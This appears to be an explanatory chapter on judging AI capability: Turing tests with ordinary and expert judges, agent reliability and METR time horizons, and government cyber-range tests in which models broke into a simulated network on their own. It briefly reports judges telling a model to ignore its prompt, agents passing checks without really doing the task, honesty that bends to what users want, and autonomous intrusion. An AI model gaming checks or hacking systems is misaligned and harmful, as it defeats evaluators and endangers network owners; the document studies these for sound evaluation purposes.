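Chen and colleagues suggest that performance may matter most when an AI system is a tool, and that internal models may matter more when researchers study the system to learn about intelligence. A school choosing a poetry tutor would need it to do more than write verses. A model like GPT-4o could be useful for explaining the ABAB rhyme scheme, and perhaps for checking whether two words in a pupil's poem rhyme. But the school would have to check any example verses the model wrote, because a pupil still learning the scheme might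 copy its mistakes.

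## Turing tests with ordinary and expert judges

Tests of rhyme schemes and false beliefs use questions fixed in advance. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and then says which one is the person. The judge can ask whatever she likes, so a machine that passes with one judge may fail with another. Language models have now passed with students and paid online participants as judges, but some people argue that only expert judges should count.

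### Turing's game and his prediction

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaces the question "Can machines think?" with one about a party game. An interrogator sends written questions to a man and a woman in another room to find out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing imagines a machine taking the man's place and asks whether the interrogator would choose wrongly as often as before.

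He also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questions. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that this figure is separate from the test itself, though people often treat it as the pass mark. A machine could fulfil the prediction even if interrogators caught it in two games out of three. In the version that researchers now use, the judge chooses between a person and a machine, so a machine that does as well as the person wins about half the time.

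### Five minutes with a stranger

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this version with 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They released the results in 2025 and published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026, together with a longer follow-up. Each judge had a split screen and five minutes to chat with a person and a machine at once (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). The two groups played 1,023 games.

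The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1, each with two prompts. One simply told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test. The other also gave it a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matches keywords and rearranges the user's words.

The follow-up had 205 new participants, who chatted for fifteen minutes. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human.

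| Machine | Length of chat | Judges chose the machine | Judges were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 5 minutes | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 5 minutes | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% | 41% |
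| Llama 3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | 56% | 44% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% | 83% |

In the follow-up, judges had three times as long but did no better against Llama. The follow-up used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5, so it doesn't show whether more time would have helped against GPT-4.5.

Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama fulfilled Turing's prediction, about 25 years late, because judges were right less than 70 percent of the time. But without a persona they did not pass the test, because judges still chose the real person as the human more often. In the comments on *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, an online post about the study, one reader said that ELIZA would have met Turing's standard in 1966. Another asked for evidence that 70 percent of people had mistaken it for a human, but the standard required only 30 percent, and ELIZA fell short of that too.

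Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. If its messages had been exactly like a person's, they would have chosen it about half the time, so they must have been responding to some difference and taking it as a sign of being human. Judges who knew this could have reversed their answers and been right 73 percent of the time.

According to Dolan, judges tended to pick as the human whoever made small typing errors, didn't know something, or answered directly without sounding formal. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that he doesn't think these are the kinds of intelligence Turing had in mind, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

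### What the persona supplied

Harding and Sharadin's definition requires success under only one set of background conditions, so GPT-4.5 would count as able to pass as human in a short chat. The prompt without a persona would then be a condition under which GPT-4.5 doesn't show this ability. That prompt told GPT-4.5 about the test, so the model didn't fail just because it was unaware of the task.

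But a prompt can also supply part of the ability that a test is meant to measure. Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that would take. They are convincing when a prompt describes a character to play, but less so when it only tells them to seem human. Jones and Bergen worked out the character for GPT-4.5.

The results support the claim that GPT-4.5 can pass as human in a five-minute chat with a stranger if someone tells it what sort of person to be. Needing a persona prompt matters little to a fraudster, who can write or copy one, but much more to someone who wants to know whether the model understands people well enough to blend in by itself. Later models may need less help.

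A full statement of the claim would also describe the judges. The students did slightly better than the Prolific participants, perhaps because judges and witnesses at the same university could ask each other about campus life.

### The chicken farmers of Delos

An argument for expert judges draws on Cicero's *On Academic Scepticism*, in which the character Lucullus argues that people can always tell a true impression from a false one. Two eggs may look the same to most of us, but chicken farmers on the island of Delos could tell them apart, so we should ask the farmers whether eggs can be told apart at all. Similarly, a student who can't tell a chatbot from a person may not know enough about chatbots.

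Suppose that every government banned changes to today's language models but let people go on using them. The public would learn the models' habits, and judges would probably catch them more often. A model that passed the Turing test in the first year might fail it in the tenth without having changed. Its early success would have depended on the judges' inexperience. On this argument, a machine should count as passing only if it would still pass after people had learned its habits.

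In 1948, Turing wrote that one man might consider an object intelligent while another might not, because the second man "would have found out the rules of its behaviour" (quoted in Rapaport, 2026, *Has AI Succeeded?*).

The philosopher Ned Block worried in 1981 that gullible judges might pass a mindless machine. Some early users of ELIZA had reacted to it as if it were a real psychotherapist. Rapaport distinguishes "credulous" judges, who have an ordinary conversation and take the machine for a person, from "incredulous" experts, who probe for weaknesses. Most of Jones and Bergen's judges knew one of their partners was a machine but still made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings.

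Turing wrote of an "average interrogator" in 1950, and said in 1952 that the jury "should not be expert about machines". Rapaport argues that a judge can know a lot about intelligence without being an expert on computers, so Turing's rule doesn't require credulous judges.

A longer test gives judges more chance to probe. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates, the computer and three people, for two hours per candidate. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

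The rules don't specify how much the judges should know about AI. A committee chooses the judges, with one member for each side of the bet and a third who takes a middle position. The two sides could therefore agree on every rule and still disagree about whether a software engineer or a retired teacher would be a fair judge.

### Do experts catch more machines?

Jones and Bergen asked their participants how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither answer was consistently related to accuracy. What judges said to the machines seems to have mattered more. They were right more often when they made an odd remark or tried to override the model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore its prompt.

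One reader of the online post tried the public version of the test and asked, "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?" The machine answered eight, and repeated this after claiming to have recounted. The person correctly answered nine and seemed puzzled by the follow-up question. A single game is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a good question can help a judge more than general knowledge of AI. It is also possible that sharper judges thought of better questions and would have done well without them.

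The best evidence for expert detection comes from articles rather than chats. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to read 300 articles, half of them written by language models. Four readers who didn't use language models for writing did little better than chance on the first 60. They flagged 57 percent of the machine-written articles but also about 52 percent of the human ones, yet rated their certainty at 4 out of 5 on average.

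Five readers who often used language models for writing flagged 93 percent of the machine-written articles in that first set and under 5 percent of the human ones. Russell and colleagues took the majority vote of these five on all 300 articles, and it was wrong only once. Nobody had trained the readers or told them which answers were right.

The researchers then tried to fool the five judges. They paid the judges for a list of the clues they used, such as frequent use of words like "crucial" and of lists of three, and told OpenAI's o1-Pro to write articles that avoided those clues. The judges' majority vote was still right on all 60 articles in that set.

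Individual experts were less reliable. One caught only 5 of 30 ordinary o1-Pro articles and none of the 30 in which the model avoided the clues, because this expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. Another relied heavily on words that ChatGPT favours. When the AI articles came from Claude, which this second expert had never used, the expert caught 80 percent of them and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the human articles.

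These results are compatible with the finding that knowledge of language models didn't help judges in chats, because an article of several hundred words contains many more clues than a few short messages. The experts also weren't a random sample of frequent users. After one frequent user did almost perfectly, Russell and colleagues looked for four more people with similar backgrounds. Their study shows that such experts exist, but not that most daily ChatGPT users could do the same.

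There is slight evidence that judges improve with practice, as the argument about frozen models predicts. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had 109 students each judge 50 transcripts of earlier Turing tests. The students' accuracy rose as they went along, even without feedback, and many said they had stopped looking for formal language and started looking for slang that seemed forced. Overall, the students were right 48.6 percent of the time, compared with 64.8 percent for the original judges, who could ask their own questions. The two groups came from different populations, which may explain some of the gap.

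### Machines as judges

Rathi and colleagues also gave the transcripts to GPT-4, which was right only 36.4 percent of the time. By 2026 machine judges were much better. Hager and colleagues tested them on 557 pairs of chats from Jones and Bergen's games, where each pair had one human and one machine witness. GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for statistical signs of machine-written text, was right 89 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 76 percent. The people who judged the same games live were right 55 percent of the time.

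The persona prompt fooled the language models almost as badly as it fooled people. Opus 4.6 was right on 96 percent of pairs without a persona and 59 percent with one, while human accuracy fell from 69 to 40 percent. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed, so the chats in which people mistook the machine for a human still contained a detectable pattern.

But GPTZero's expertise is narrow. It was right on only 59 percent of the pairs with ELIZA, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time. ELIZA's text doesn't have the statistical pattern of a modern language model, so GPTZero often missed it, even though its replies were obviously a machine's.

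Hager and colleagues warn that the best judges were newer than the models they judged and may have seen those models' writing in training, so it is harder to say how well they would detect a current model. But this also fits the argument about frozen models, since GPT-4.5's old chats stayed the same while later judges may have had more chance to learn how it writes.

### Judges who know the person

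Judges can also be experts on the person a machine imitates. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build several imitations of that person from a small language model. Judges ranked the volunteer's real replies and the imitations' replies by how likely each was to come from the volunteer.

Seven of the volunteer's friends most often ranked the real reply first. Five strangers, who had read only a short profile of the volunteer, preferred one of the imitations to the real replies. That imitation retrieved relevant old messages but had no further training in how the volunteer wrote, and the friends found imitations of this kind among the least convincing. The strangers could judge only whether a reply sounded like a plausible person, not whether it sounded like the volunteer.

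Wellyanto and colleagues got a less clear result in live chats. They built an imitation of their lead author from his messages and other personal information, and had it judged by his friends, who didn't know that a machine was playing. In ten rounds where another friend also pretended to be the author, the judges chose the machine seven times. In twenty rounds against the author himself, they chose him thirteen times. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the study doesn't establish whether the machine was more convincing than his friends or less convincing than he was.

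The researchers had also run the game with people only. Judges had to tell a friend from a second friend who was imitating the first, and they were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not clearly better than guessing. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and could not ask unrelated personal questions. Under these rules, even people who knew each other well often failed to recognise each other, so a machine that fools a friend in such a game may succeed because of the rules.

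### How expert should a judge be?

One objection to requiring expert judges is that no machine could ever satisfy the requirement, because whenever one passed, someone could ask for a judge with more practice, more time or a better detection program. Cicero made a similar point against Lucullus when he asked how anyone could tell apart a hundred wax seals stamped with the same ring. He said that for his purposes it didn't matter whether things were identical or merely indistinguishable.

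A machine could in principle be as hard to tell from a person as Cicero's seals are from one another. If it produced the same range of messages as people do, equally often and in the same situations, no judge, however expert, could beat chance by reading them. Such a machine would meet the demand for ever better judges, but no series of tests could prove that it had, because the next judge might notice something the others had missed.

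Testers could limit how much judges prepare, for example by letting them study 100 labelled chats from the same model before the test. Any single number would be arbitrary, so testers could report judges' accuracy after 10, 100 and 1,000 chats. A model that stopped fooling judges after they had studied ten chats would have a much weaker claim to pass than one that still fooled them after a thousand.

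Expert judges must also recognise human writing. Some of the non-users in Russell and colleagues' study took any neutral tone as a sign of AI. A judge who did this consistently might identify many machine-written texts, but would also wrongly accuse many human writers. In a three-party test, this habit would help only if the machine sounded more neutral than the person. In a test with one writer at a time, researchers need to report false accusations alongside correct detections.

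The judge's area of expertise also matters. A spy may speak a foreign language very well and still be identified by her accent. Likewise, a reader may recognise a language model by its frequent use of "crucial", but this mannerism doesn't show a gap in its ability to hold a conversation. If the test is supposed to measure that ability, or understanding on an ability-based account, judges should look for things the machine can't do and ignore its mannerisms. Failing to count the words in a sentence would then reveal a gap in the machine's ability, though only a small one.

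If one judge can reliably pick out a machine, even by its accent alone, then the machine is not indistinguishable from a human. The judge can be a person or a computer program. GPTZero could usually tell GPT-4.5 with a persona apart from people in Jones and Bergen's games, so the model was not indistinguishable from them.

GPT-4.5 passed as human with ordinary people in a short chat, and that result stands even if experts can later identify it as a chatbot. A dating site that wanted to protect its members from chatbots would need to know how well both ordinary people and experts can detect them. Members would often be fooled, so the site couldn't rely on them for detection. A program like GPTZero might catch many of the chatbots, but the site would have to keep testing it on new models and check how often it wrongly flagged real members.

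## Software agents that succeed only some of the time

The result of a Turing test can change because a different judge asks different questions, but an AI agent can succeed at a job one day and fail at the same job the next. An agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal in steps, such as reading files, writing code and running it. The model chooses its words partly at random, and a bad choice early on can spoil the later steps.

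How often an agent must succeed before we can say it is able to do a job depends on the job. A basketball player who makes 80 percent of her free throws is very good at them, but nobody would say that a pilot can land a plane if he crashes one time in five. Jaster's account of ability requires success in a "sufficiently high proportion" of cases, but someone still has to decide what proportion is high enough.

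### At least once, or every time

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with the same probability p on each attempt, and that its attempts are independent. Testers commonly report one of two scores for k attempts. The pass@k score is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The pass^k score is the probability that every attempt succeeds, which is pᵏ.

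If an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in eight attempts is 1 − 0.2⁸, or more than 99.99 percent. The probability that it succeeds all eight times is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent. The table shows both probabilities for other success rates.

| Success on one attempt | At least one success in 8 | Success in all 8 |
|---|---|---|
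| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | over 99.99% | 17% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| 95% | over 99.99% | 66% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 92% |

Someone who asks an agent for eight birdhouse designs and builds the best one needs only one good design, but a shop that uses an agent to refund eight customers needs all eight refunds to be right. A single job with eight parts can also require all eight to be right, although an agent that notices its own mistakes may do better on such a job than the figures in the last column.

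The average score on a benchmark of many tasks doesn't determine either of these numbers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives a real example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

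If the agent succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, its average success rate is 50 percent. In eight attempts at each task, it would solve about 67 percent of the tasks at least once and about 33 percent every time. An agent with a 50 percent chance on every task would have the same average, but it would solve about 99.6 percent of the tasks at least once and about 0.4 percent every time.

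An agent that succeeds on every test run may still fail the task some of the time. METR now runs an agent six times on each task, and an agent that solves a task 90 percent of the time would succeed on all six runs more than half the time.

### Measuring agents by the length of the task

An agent's success rate also depends on how hard the tasks are. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It introduces the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, at which an agent succeeds half the time.

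METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. To measure how long a task takes, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work quickly. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours would give two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.

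A program scores the agent's work. METR also looks for runs in which the agent passed without really doing the task, and people review the suspicious ones.

The next step is to fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the agent's results. If t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, the agent's chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

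When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. Logarithms to base 2 count doublings, so every time the task gets half as long, the exponent changes by β and success becomes more likely. To find the length at which the agent succeeds with probability p, we can rearrange the formula:

t = h / 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). At 60 minutes the log-odds are 0, so reaching 1.39 takes 1.39 / 0.6, or about 2.31, halvings of the task length.

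The gap between the two horizons is similar for real agents. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdko, *tdko's Shortform*, August 2025). These times measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent worked. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Horizons have since become much longer and harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task collection has few very long tasks and that the human completion times for many of those are guesses. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were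 unreliable.

### Why METR uses 50 percent

METR uses a 50% success rate mostly for practical reasons, although few employers would keep someone who failed at half of her tasks. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks. Those tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. For the agent in the example, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 18 seconds.

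Broken tasks would also matter much more for a 99% horizon. If the scoring program wrongly rejected every answer to one task in fifty, a perfect agent would appear to succeed 98% of the time and would have no 99% horizon. The same fault would have little effect on a 50% horizon.

METR adds that the trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar and that it expects the same at higher success rates. This is a good reason to track progress with the 50% horizon. But a user can't work out from that horizon alone how long a task she can hand over, because that also depends on the slope of the agent's success curve. The table compares the agent from the example with another that has the same 50% horizon but a curve five times as steep.

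| Chance of success | Task length with slope 0.6 | Task length with slope 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18 seconds | 21 minutes |
| 90% | 5 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 20% | 5 hours | 83 minutes |

The 50% horizon alone would not help a user choose between the two agents. The one with the steeper curve would be the better choice for doing half-hour tasks dependably, and the other would be better for a five-hour task that can be attempted many times.

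### Capabilities as curves

In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that measuring a capability should produce a curve of this kind. They treat capabilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. Just as we measure a glass's fragility by finding the force at which it breaks, they argue, we should measure a system's capability by finding how its chance of success changes as the task becomes more demanding.

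They write this as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given features π of the situation and properties θ of the system. For arithmetic, v is a correct answer, and π might include the number of steps, digits and carries in the sum. The tester holds the system fixed, varies these features and records how often it succeeds. A single number can be a fair summary if it comes from the relationship between the features and the success rate, for example the largest number of steps at which the system still nearly always succeeds.

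Voudouris and colleagues distinguish capabilities from propensities, which are dispositions that vary with incentives rather than with difficulty. For instance, an assistant's honesty may depend on how much the user seems to want a particular answer.

We can learn little about such a curve from an average benchmark score. They compare a score of 62.5 percent on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea by dipping in some marked tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. If five of the eight indicators react, the tea has a temperature of "62.5%". Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but so would the same tea if someone replaced a tube with another piece of chocolate.

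The agent with the 60-minute horizon shows the same problem. It succeeds on 77 percent of 15-minute tasks and 23 percent of four-hour tasks, so it would score 50 percent on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. If the testers dropped the long tasks to save money, the same agent would score 77 percent.

Voudouris and colleagues also reject worst-case results from adversarial prompting as measurements. They aim this objection mainly at tests of propensities, in which people search for prompts that make a model do something harmful. Such a search covers a tiny part of the possible situations, chosen because the searchers expect trouble there. It can't show whether the model would act harmfully in many situations or only under contrived provocation. The objection applies to capabilities too. If a search finds one sum that a model gets wrong, we learn that the model can fail, but not whether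 its success rate starts to drop with five-digit numbers or fifty-digit ones.

But an adversarial test can reveal a kind of difficulty that nobody had thought to vary, even if it is a poor way to measure how the success rate changes with that difficulty. Before the attacks on KataGo, a tester would probably have varied the strength of its opponent and not the shape of the groups of stones. Once the attackers had found KataGo's weakness with loop-shaped groups, researchers could vary the size and liberties of those groups and measure how often KataGo misjudged them.

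### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Voudouris and colleagues recommend a four-step approach. The tester specifies exactly which system is under test, proposes what makes the tasks hard, measures that feature without looking at the system's results, and then maps how success depends on it.

METR's method does well on the last two because it fits a curve to repeated runs and measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, not by the agents' failures. GPT-5's time horizon therefore does not depend on which other models METR tested. Many other researchers use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates item difficulty and test-taker ability together from a table of right and wrong answers. Voudouris and colleagues object that an item then counts as difficult merely because many systems failed it, and that a model's measured ability can change when testers add other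 models to the table.

METR also states fairly clearly that it tests a model together with the software that gives it tools. It chooses and adjusts that software for each model using a small, separate set of tasks. This fits the view of Harding and Sharadin, who prefer to compare models under the conditions that suit each one best. But a company that runs the same model in different software might get a different curve.

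The weak point is the explanation of what makes a task hard. A task may take a person three hours because it needs a clever idea, or because it needs a lot of reading and typing, which an agent can do in minutes. METR excludes some cases of the second kind. For example, it would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But GPT-5 always solved some tasks of around two hours and never solved others, which suggests that human time still leaves out much of what makes a task hard.

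Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. In data on 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty rose this way over most task lengths but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Improving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

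This especially affects 80% horizons. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, which lies in the flat stretch. If a model is about as likely to solve a 5-minute task as a 25-minute one, a small change in its success rate could change its 80% horizon considerably. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that the published 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20 percent longer, but cannot rule out anything from no change to 50 percent longer.

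The human times also contain errors. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would make horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Accounting for people's failed attempts would lengthen them by 28 to 47 percent. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. So the time horizon is better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of what a particular agent can do in an hour.

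A measure closer to what Voudouris and colleagues want would use several kinds of difficulty at once. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, list 18 capabilities, including working memory and theory of mind. A language model follows written rules to rate how much of each capability a test item demands, from 0 to 5. The researchers then estimate the level of demand at which an AI system starts to fail. Because the ratings follow standards that people wrote and aren't based on which items models get wrong, using a language model to rate tests for language models is less circular than it may seem.

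They compare a capability to a high jumper's ability. If an athlete clears any bar up to two metres and fails at anything higher, we can predict that she will fail at three metres. We can predict little from her clearing 85 percent of her attempts unless we also know how high the bars were.

Such an athlete has an extremely steep curve. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses the same type of logistic formula as METR, in which the chance of success depends on capability minus difficulty, multiplied by a steepness parameter. As this parameter grows, the curve turns into a step. For a system with such a curve, "it can do this" would be either true or false of nearly every task. When difficulty is measured by how long tasks take humans, the curves of current agents slope so gently that the agents succeed only some of the time on a very wide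 range of tasks.

### Has reliability kept up?

The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes this growth mainly to agents' greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

We can check this by comparing the two horizons. If agents were improving at occasional but not steady success, the 80% horizon would grow more slowly than the 50% horizon. METR finds similar trends for both. GPT-5, for example, beat the previous record by about 25 percent at both levels. Compared with o3, an earlier OpenAI model, its 50% horizon was about 50 percent longer and its 80% horizon only 25 percent longer, so a comparison of two models can differ from the overall trend.

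Even if both horizons grow at the same rate, an agent takes a long time to become highly reliable on a given task. For the agent with a slope of 0.6, each doubling of its horizon multiplies the odds of success on any particular task by about 1.8. Raising its success on an hour-long task from 50 to 80 percent takes 2.3 doublings, or 16 months at seven months per doubling. Going from 80 to 99 percent takes another 5.3 doublings, or about three more years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would shorten these periods to 9 and 21 months. An agent's average score could therefore rise for years before the agent is usable for someone who needs 99 percent reliability.

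Prunty and colleagues argue that businesses should worry less about how often a system fails than about whether they can predict its failures. A bookkeeping agent might handle 80 percent of invoices perfectly and always fail on those in foreign currencies. Its owner can give the foreign invoices to a person and trust the agent with the rest. Another agent might get 90 percent right but make mistakes that follow no pattern, so somebody has to check every invoice. The first agent is probably more useful despite its lower success rate. We can also say, in the ordinary sense, that it can process invoices if they are in the domestic currency.

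### When someone needs a yes or no

If testers publish a curve of success rate against task length, readers can apply their own standards, and the testers don't have to decide how reliable an agent must be to count as capable. With the curve for the 60-minute agent, a user who needs 80 percent success can read off 12 minutes, and one who is happy with 50 percent can read off an hour.

But the curve holds only for tasks like the ones METR used, which are self-contained and have clear goals. METR warns that agents do worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated horizons at 80 percent success from METR's results and compared them with those OpenAI and Google had measured on their own internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference may come from the extrapolation,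 since the figures were not METR's own measurements of the same models. Still, a manager who relied on the 12-minute figure from METR's curve could greatly overestimate what an agent can do in her own office.

People also have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to give an agent access to a firm's accounts or whether a legal duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities applies. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a yes-or-no test. The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two in the title, real tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it sets for employees.

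A yes-or-no answer is useful to Epoch AI, which wants to know whether a model could replace a colleague, but less useful to a firm with lower standards, because it doesn't distinguish a model that narrowly missed from one that failed completely.

A yes-or-no answer can also imply more precision than the measurements allow. Suppose a regulation applied to any agent with a 50% horizon above eight hours. The best estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the confidence interval started at 5.3 hours, so an official could not be sure whether the regulation applied. The regulation would have to specify whether the developer must show that the horizon is below eight hours or the regulator must show that it is above. With an interval this wide, the burden of proof could matter more than the choice of eight hours as the threshold.

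An evaluation can report a curve of success rates by task length and also use a threshold, as long as it states the threshold and the reason for it. The curve shows whether a claim such as "This agent completes 80 percent of 12-minute software tasks" is true. It is best to choose the threshold before seeing the results, since a company that chose afterwards could pick one its product already met.

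### When mistakes are cheap to catch

The right threshold depends largely on the consequences of the agent's mistakes. Let p be the agent's success rate, B the benefit of a correct result, and L the loss from a wrong one that nobody notices. Using the agent is worthwhile on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)L, so p must be greater than L / (B + L). If a correct result saves an hour and an unnoticed mistake wastes four hours, the agent has to succeed more than 80 percent of the time. If the mistake wastes 99 hours, the agent has to succeed more than 99 percent of the time.

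An agent that fails on most of its attempts could still be worth using if its results are quick to check. Suppose a person would need an hour to do a task and ten minutes to check the agent's result. If running the agent costs almost nothing, she can let it try again until it succeeds. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, this takes 1/p attempts on average, so she spends an average of 10/p minutes checking and saves time as long as p is above one in six.

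The threshold can fall much further if a computer does the checking. If an agent writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can verify every step. The checker rejects wrong proofs, so they waste only computing time. If the agent has a 5 percent chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, 90 attempts give it a 99 percent chance of at least one correct proof. A mathematician who wants the theorem proved therefore has good reason to say that the agent can prove it, though she would have no reason to trust its first proof without checking it.

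Extra attempts help only if the agent has some chance of success. GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the two-hour tasks, and retrying may do nothing for tasks like those. A proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone has to check that this statement matches what the mathematician meant.

Software tests are a weaker check than a proof checker, because code can pass every test and still be hard to use or maintain. METR found that agents' success dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A user who accepts whatever passes the tests will therefore probably accept some bad work.

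Other tasks have no automatic check. In November 2026 METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

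Repeated attempts help much less here because a researcher has to read each design. Suppose it takes her an hour to judge one and ten hours to produce a good one herself. At the 5 percent success rate that was plenty for the mathematician, she would need twenty hours on average to find a good design, twice as long as doing the work alone.

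## Cyberattack tests without defenders

A criminal who breaks into a computer network can usually tell that he has succeeded. He doesn't need an expert to judge each attempt, so an agent that nearly always fails could still be useful to him. People who test AI systems for dangerous capabilities therefore worry even about success rates that would be too low for a commercial product. In December 2026 a British government body published a test in which two models succeeded every time, though several conditions made the attack easier.

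### The Zero Energy network

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models did on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into by itself. The network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

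The institute had planted a weak route into each of its earlier ranges. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of them, a small, weakly defended network called The Last Ones. A model might do well on such a range partly because it recognises the kinds of weakness that test designers plant. Zero Energy has no planted route. According to the institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether a model could, on its own, find a way to attack the network and use it successfully.

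| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute spent five months building the network, not attacking it. Some news coverage had compared those five months with the model's five hours.

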